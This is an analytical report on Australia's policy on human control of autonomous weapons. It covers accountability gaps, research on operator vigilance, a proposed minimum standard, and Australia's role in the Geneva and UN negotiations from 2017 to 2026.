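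Others share Sanders's objection to the missing standards. At a conference hosted by the University of Queensland, participants from government, universities and industry agreed that the scheme now needed detailed work. Standards need to vary by weapon and place, which is a reason not to set one universal number, but Australia could still publish a worked example with the standards it would apply.

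### Who is responsible?

Spreading control over many people can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Sanders warns that each office might assume that legal compliance is another office's job. The valley strike illustrates how this could happen.

| Person | Action | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Built a camera that detects vehicles | The specification did not mention people on foot |
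| Tester | Recorded that the camera cannot detect people | The test report warned everyone who read it |
| Legal reviewer | Approved use in uninhabited areas | Nobody lived in the valley |
| Planner | Allowed a six-hour flight | The manual permitted it |
| Commander | Checked the imagery and launched | There were no civilians at 6 am |

All five statements could be true. The harm came from the combination of a camera with a known weakness, a long flight and a condition that covered where people live but not where they might flee. The Australian state would still be responsible for an unlawful strike, but an investigator might struggle to show that any one person had done wrong.

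Participants in the 2019 Canberra workshop suggested sharing responsibility among everyone who contributed to a decision. This is fair in principle, but blame shared among 40 people may deter none of them. The Accountable Officer in the 2026 policy is a better answer, because a named official must accept the munition's limits in writing. That official would still need a duty to tell the commander what "uninhabited" was meant to exclude. Boulanin and colleagues write that several people can check one another if each has a clear role, such as watching the target or watching the surroundings, but they warn that dividing the roles poorly would weaken control.

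The opposite danger is that an operator takes the blame for a wider failure, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". DSTG suggests that Defence study a civilian example from 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its driver was supposed to be monitoring it. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, although Uber's engineers had designed the software and its managers had decided how to supervise the tests.

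A badly written rule on human control could create more of these cases. Suppose a treaty required only that a person approve each strike. A government could comply by giving a junior operator ten seconds and a blurred picture. The operator would have little chance of spotting a mistake but would be the obvious person to blame. A rule that also guaranteed enough time, information and authority to refuse would give the operator real control, which would make their share of the responsibility fairer.

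### Does a person at the final step help?

People are often poor supervisors of machines that usually work. Boulanin and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which 24 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched for engine faults. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes of the first of four 30-minute sessions, the people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures well whether or not the reliability varied.

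The experiment suggests that a crew watching a single munition could be a useful safeguard, while an operator with several other jobs might not be. The experiment was a short simulation, so it can't show how well a crew would notice people on a road after five uneventful hours.

In 2003 American Patriot air defence systems were involved in two friendly fire incidents in Iraq. Boulanin and colleagues attribute them to operators who could not regain a grasp of the situation in time. The commander in charge described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Too little trust in a system can also be deadly. Boulanin and colleagues use this to explain the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made the final decision, wrongly, to shoot down an airliner with 290 people on board.

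Adding supervisors may help, but it removes much of the saving in personnel. Murphy and Burke, whose work Boulanin and colleagues describe, proposed a formula for a safe number of people:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

In the 2018 Allied IMPACT exercise, one operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles. If each vehicle carried one payload, the formula would give a crew of 35 (17 + 17 + 1). The formula may not hold for newer systems, but it shows that careful supervision could require far more people than the single operator Vine hoped would guide a swarm.

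DSTG notes that human intervention can be counterproductive when events move very fast, as with automatic defences that react faster than any person could. This supports Australia's case when the weapon is a missile defence system, but much less when it is a munition that circles for hours before finding a target.

Recent studies of military decision support warn of a less visible loss of control. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* argues that software can narrow the options a commander considers while leaving the commander nominally in charge. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders who defer to a machine gradually lose the intuition that comes from practice. They also warn that forces relying on the same models lose the variety of thinking that would help someone recognise a shared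 error. Mackiewicz (2026) writes in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that stress and organisational pressure make decisions less reliable, especially when time is short. These mechanisms are plausible, but the arguments for them rest on military theory and an assessment of strengths and weaknesses, which do not establish how often commanders would make a wrong decision.

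The same concern appears throughout the Australian Army Journal's 2026 special issue. Its editors, Assaad and colleagues, ask whether armed forces can keep operators from becoming "morally inert actioning devices", and how legal responsibility can be maintained when many people and machines shape a decision. The issue includes an article by Bode and Nadibaidze on human control and judgement across the life of military AI, and one by Assaad and Hepworth on decision-support systems and "the erosion of technical integrity".

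Even an unreliable supervisor may prevent some harm if people at earlier stages stay as careful as they would be without one. For example, if 20 out of 1,000 attacks would mistakenly hit civilians, a tired crew that notices 30 per cent of the mistakes would prevent six. But if designers and planners took less care because they expected the crew to catch errors, and the number of mistakes rose to 30, the crew would prevent nine and miss 21, one more than if there had been no final check.

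Defence could measure both effects. It could put crews through simulated flights of different lengths, introduce civilians at unexpected moments, and record how many attacks the crews stopped. Some crews could watch several munitions and others only one. Separate teams could plan the same attacks, with only some teams promised a supervisor, which would show whether the promise made them less careful.

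### A minimum standard within the sequence

The two positions are more compatible than they seem in the debate. The ICRC does not want to abolish legal reviews or training, and Australia does not object to supervising a weapon that needs it. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues for combining the two approaches, with legal checks throughout a system's life and human judgement suited to the context. Boulanin and colleagues would first establish what a person must be able to do during an attack. Engineers can then design the controls, testers can check that crews can use them, and lawyers can make them a condition of approval.

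A minimum standard built from the SIPRI and ICRC proposals and Sanders's reply might have three parts:

1. Before activation, a commander must be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects for the whole time it could strike.
2. If circumstances might change enough to upset that judgement, a trained person must supervise the attack with the information, time and means to stop it.
3. If nobody can supervise it, the weapon must not be able to attack.

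This would fit among Australia's existing controls on the use of force, and the earlier stages would prepare for it. The table shows how it would apply to three weapons.

| Weapon | Result |
|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode in mid-ocean | Permitted if the captain can be reasonably certain that only missiles will match the target profile. A sailor can also stop the gun. |
| Radar-hunting munition with live video and a recall radio | Permitted if trials show that the crew can notice civilians and recall it in time |
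| Six-hour munition beyond radio range in the valley | Not permitted, because people could arrive and nobody could respond |

The same standard allows the gun to fire at machine speed and keeps the munition out of the valley. Australia could therefore accept the standard without giving up Campbell's point that the useful moment for a human decision varies. It could also adopt the standard in its own policy, whether or not other governments agreed to a treaty.

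Some disagreements would remain. Each government would decide for itself what counts as reasonable certainty, so one might approve a flight that another would forbid. The ICRC would also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, even supervised ones. SafeGround's *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020) calls for a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. Campaigners who object to a machine selecting whom to kill would not be satisfied by a supervisor's power to interrupt, because the machine would still have made the choice whenever the supervisor did nothing.

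## Australia in the Geneva negotiations, 2017 to 2026

Australia could adopt a minimum standard of human control on its own, but it would bind other countries only if their governments agreed to it. Australian diplomats have spent nearly ten years in the GGE discussing whether such an agreement is needed and what it should contain.

In 2015, before the GGE existed, a Senate committee recommended that the government support international efforts to establish a regulatory regime for autonomous weapons. The recommendation followed an inquiry into the ADF's drones and other uncrewed platforms. A regulatory regime could be a treaty, voluntary standards or something in between, so the committee was not necessarily asking for a ban.

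### Why Australia called a ban premature

When the GGE first met, in November 2017, Australia (2017) said that a "sweeping prohibition" was premature and that it remained committed to reviewing new weapons under Article 36. It also warned that cheap autonomous weapons could reach armed groups or irresponsible governments, because the technology has no "traceable precursor materials", and that people could easily convert civilian products into weapons. Article 36 reviews do little about these dangers, because each state reviews its own weapons and an armed group that copies a program will not review it.

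A year later, Australia explained why it considered a ban premature. Governments had not agreed on a definition of the weapons, there was no broad understanding of the technology or its military uses, and some delegations doubted that the weapons under discussion existed or ever would. Australia added that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". A government that believes this would lose little by agreeing to ban such systems, though it might worry about how others would define "unpredictable". Australia instead asked the GGE to look at how modern armed forces exercise human control, and made this the subject of its 2019 paper.

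An objection that a ban is premature should weaken as governments learn about the technology and agree on terms, but neither statement specified how much agreement would be enough. In August 2021, Defence gave much the same answer to questions from Josh Wilson, a member of parliament. It rejected new regulation as well as a ban, citing "a lack of consensus and understanding of the technology", according to *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* (McNabb, 2021).

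### How the GGE received the 2019 paper

The chair's summary of the 2019 talks records that "a few delegations" described national procedures for controlling weapons at various stages of their life cycle, as Australia's paper did, but it does not name the countries that spoke. The summary is an addendum to the *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

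Australia's paper did not settle the question it was meant to answer, because delegations disagreed about the final stage of human control. They raised few objections to the idea that people can exercise responsibility at several stages. Several thought human control depended on being able to intervene after activating a weapon. Others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene, and some noted that many existing weapons do not allow real-time supervision. Another view was that a human judgement stays valid only if it is made reasonably close in time to the attack.

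The GGE's guiding principle that human–machine interaction "may take various forms" over a weapon's life cycle closely resembles the Australian approach. The other ten guiding principles date from 2018, but the GGE added this one in August 2019, five months after Australia submitted its paper, so the paper could have influenced it.

But the idea was older than the paper. One of the 2018 principles called on states to consider human responsibility across a weapon's "entire life cycle", and the GGE also discussed the "touchpoints" at which people and machines interact that year. Other countries also described their national controls. The published documents show a similarity, but to show influence, a historian would need drafts or negotiators' accounts that trace the wording to the Australian delegation.

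### The proposals with allies in 2022 and 2023

In August 2022, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*. The six governments were most concerned with weapons that select and engage targets without the operator having identified a specific target before activation. The invented radar-hunting munition is one such weapon.

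Their paper would prohibit the use of any autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with the law of war for some other reason. Existing law already forbids all of these. To stop such weapons from being developed, the paper adds four rules for designers:

- They must not design a weapon to attack civilians.
- They must not design a weapon that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm.
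- They must not design autonomous functions to conduct attacks for which the human command using the weapon would not be responsible.
- They must develop weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control, as far as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances.

The last rule could exclude some unpredictable weapons, but the paper does not specify how accurately someone must be able to anticipate the effects.

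For other autonomous weapons, the paper lists good practices that cover most of Australia's nine stages.

| Stage in Australia's 2019 paper | Closest measures in the 2022 proposal |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Policies, doctrine and national laws that hold personnel accountable |
| 2. Design and development | Controls that operators can readily understand; protection against hacking |
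| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Tests in realistic conditions; legal reviews |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | Training on what the system can and cannot do; certification where feasible |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | None |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Limits on target types, duration, area and scale |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Only the general training practice |
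| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Rules of engagement; a responsible command |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Incident reports and investigations |

The similarity is again weak evidence of Australian influence. The six governments cite a single paragraph of the GGE's 2019 report as the source for six of the twelve practices in the main list. All six governments also train their forces and issue rules of engagement, so any of them could have suggested these practices.

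The paper refers to human–machine interaction, human judgement and a responsible chain of command, but never uses the phrase "human control" on its own. Commanders and operators must make certain judgements "in good faith", based on the information available to them at the time. The paper uses "must" for the prohibitions but says only that measures to prevent unintended attacks "can include" limits on where and for how long a weapon operates.

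In the example of the six-hour munition in the valley, the commander studied the morning's imagery in good faith and found no civilians. The 2022 paper does not require a recall radio or a shorter flight, so whether the launch was permissible would depend on how lawyers applied the existing rules on precautions and proportionality. The minimum standard in the previous section would have prevented the launch.

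The six governments were firmer about modified weapons, saying that a state must review a weapon again if a modification significantly changes how forces use it. A government could still argue that retraining a camera did not significantly change the weapon's use.

In 2023, the same governments and Poland submitted draft articles, which looked more like the text of an agreement and whose title referred to "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law". The articles were again based on what the law of war already forbids, rather than on a separate duty to keep weapons under human control. Australia was now willing to write prohibitions into an international text, which was a change from 2017, but it proposed to ban only weapons that nobody could lawfully use anyway.

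### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, took up autonomous weapons in 2023. Australia voted for its resolutions on the subject in 2023, 2024 and 2025, as did more than 150 other states each time. SafeGround complains that Australia helped narrow the 2024 resolution before the vote. Australia could have done so and still voted for the final text.

The 2024 resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Australia delivered a joint statement there for 21 states, including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The 21 states argued that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards" (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). They said the GGE has the necessary legal, military and technical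 expertise, and offers the best chance of an outcome every state could accept.

The statement was about where to negotiate, not what to agree on. France signed it and said in September 2026 that it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument within the CCW. Australia's signature therefore does not show whether it wanted a treaty.

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution went further, calling on CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 156 states supported the text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Australia voted for it, although its main ally, the United States, voted against. Australia thereby accepted negotiations as an eventual goal, but the resolution set no date for them and did not require the instrument to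 be binding.

### Human judgement and control in the rolling text

In 2023, the CCW's members asked the GGE to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the group from 2024 and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons to attack civilians. It would also bar states from making or acquiring any autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. States could keep the minimum number of such weapons needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. For lawful weapons, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

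"Context-appropriate" allows for the variation that Australia had always emphasised. The full phrase combines "judgement", which American policy uses, with "control", which Australia and the United States had objected to in 2019.

The chair also moved this phrase from Box II to Box III of the draft. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that Box II covers existing obligations under the law of war, while Box III covers those specific to autonomous weapons. Australia argued in 2019 that human control merely restates existing law, which would put it in Box II. Its place in Box III could support the view that autonomous weapons need their own rule.

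Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) still found the wording too weak. The draft listed useful criteria for keeping human judgement and control, but did not prohibit systems that inherently lack them. For example, under a duty to maintain control, commanders would have to decide whether each launch of a munition with no radio, time limit or geographic boundary met the criteria, whereas a prohibition would stop militaries from stocking it. The statement also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

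In its published texts from this period, Australia supports the GGE's work but takes no position on these points. In a working paper for the CCW's November 2025 meeting, Australia (2025) said it was convinced that the convention could deal with new weapons and promised to "do its utmost to contribute to a successful GGE outcome". Neither this paper nor the joint statement of May 2025 discusses what wording an instrument should use for human judgement and control.

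Australia spoke more often at the March 2026 session than all but five of the countries counted in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots. Those five countries spoke at least ten times each. How often a country spoke did not indicate whether it supported a binding instrument. By Automated Decision Research's count, 13 of the 26 most active countries supported one, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

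By 4 September 2026, 76 states had backed the text as a basis for negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Australia's statements do not confirm that it was one of them. It had praised the chair, defended the forum and voted for a resolution that looked ahead to negotiations, but none of these steps amounted to saying that the text was ready for negotiation. A coalition led by Brazil explicitly said that it was ready in September 2025, on behalf of 42 states. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) also welcomed "growing convergence" on context-appropriate human judgement and control.

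### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after late changes removed some of the wording the 76 states had supported. Delegations gave their views on the report a few days later, at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of that debate, records both relief and disappointment.

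The governments had agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons, which the United States said had "long eluded us". The agreement removed one of Australia's 2018 reasons for calling a ban premature, though the description was not a full legal definition and governments could still disagree about particular weapons.

The report requires human judgement and control to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. Italy says people can exercise this judgement and control "directly or indirectly". This suits Australia's approach, because a commander who confines a munition to a defined area is controlling it indirectly. Türkiye gave an even more permissive reading at the GGE's closing session. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to judgement and control create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant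 direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

Brazil and Ireland regretted that the report no longer referred to reliability, predictability and traceability. Norway had wanted a person to authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets. The ICRC called the lack of specific operational guidance a "missed opportunity". Austria blamed a few delegations, without naming them, for proposing many of the changes at the last minute.

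France and the United States said the GGE still had to work out when states should review a weapon again after changing it. Australia and the United States had proposed a rule on this in 2022. Australia's domestic rules were stricter on this point than anything the GGE could agree on, since Defence's 2020 instruction already required a new review of any "materially modified" weapon.

### The Review Conference

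At the preparatory meeting, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway were among the states that wanted a mandate to negotiate. India preferred to continue deliberating. Singapore warned that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, four of Australia's five partners from 2022, all said they wanted the work to continue in the CCW, and none called for a binding treaty.

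Australia did not speak in that debate or, according to a separate United Nations transcript, in the general exchange of views the day before. A country may stay silent because others have already made its points or because it wants room to negotiate, so Australia's silence is not evidence of opposition.

Some states had also prepared for a deadlock. Palestine suggested that if the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, governments should convene a dedicated conference on autonomous weapons under Article 8 of the convention. A majority of the CCW's members can call one. Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments to support a mandate for a protocol, and also pointed to a procedural option if they could not reach consensus.

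The Review Conference met from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. According to Løvold's account of the final night, Russian objections weakened the mandate from negotiating prohibitions and restrictions to one to "elaborate" an instrument. The GGE has 2027 and 2028 to do this. The members left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

Any member could have blocked this result, so Australia at least accepted it by not objecting. That does not show whether it would have accepted the stronger mandate that Russia rejected, and Australia does not appear to have publicly explained its position. It could support the final wording without giving up its earlier view that existing law is sufficient, because "an instrument" could be a treaty with new prohibitions or a voluntary document like the one Australia co-sponsored in 2022.

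### The campaigners' case and the government's answer

Australian campaigners have criticised the government's position and its conduct in Geneva. McNabb, writing with SafeGround, described the delegation's contributions to the September 2021 session as constructive on minor wording but harmful on the main issues, because the delegation rejected proposals to spell out limits on autonomy. She grouped Australia with Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* that the government seemed "unwilling to place any limits" on autonomous weapons.

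Australia reviews its weapons and has proposed international prohibitions, and its paper on the system of control describes limits at every stage, so "any limits" goes too far. Critics could more accurately say that the proposed prohibitions add little to existing law and that Australia has not committed itself to a minimum of human control during an attack.

The government's main answers are that regulation is premature, that autonomous weapons might save lives, and that only the CCW can produce rules the major military powers will accept. The claim about saving lives, which Defence repeated to Wilson in 2021, is a reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but it is a weaker argument against the treaty SafeGround proposed in 2025. That treaty would ban only weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. It could still allow a weapon that hits enemy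 radars more accurately than a human crew does, provided that people could control it.

The argument about the CCW is stronger, because a treaty does not restrain a country that stays outside it. In 2025, SafeGround said that "no decisive progress" was possible in the CCW. The GGE's consensus report was a considerable achievement by that standard, but the retreat at the Review Conference supported SafeGround's point that a few states can use the consensus rule to block the others. Australia itself complained in its November 2025 paper that members had cut that year's meeting to one day, and it demanded an end to "obstructionist tactics". In a second paper, submitted for a group of states, Australia (2025) defended the right of campaign groups and other observers, including its own critics, to take part in the talks.

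Australia's support for the landmine ban also weakens its case for keeping the talks in the CCW. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, and Russia and the United States never joined it. Australia did, and in its November 2025 paper it reaffirmed an "unwavering commitment" to ending the suffering these mines cause and to strengthening the ban's norms. The comparison is limited because an armed force can give up mines more easily than software that may soon be in most of its weapons. But Australia evidently thinks a treaty can be worth having without the largest military powers, and it has not explained why autonomous weapons should be different.
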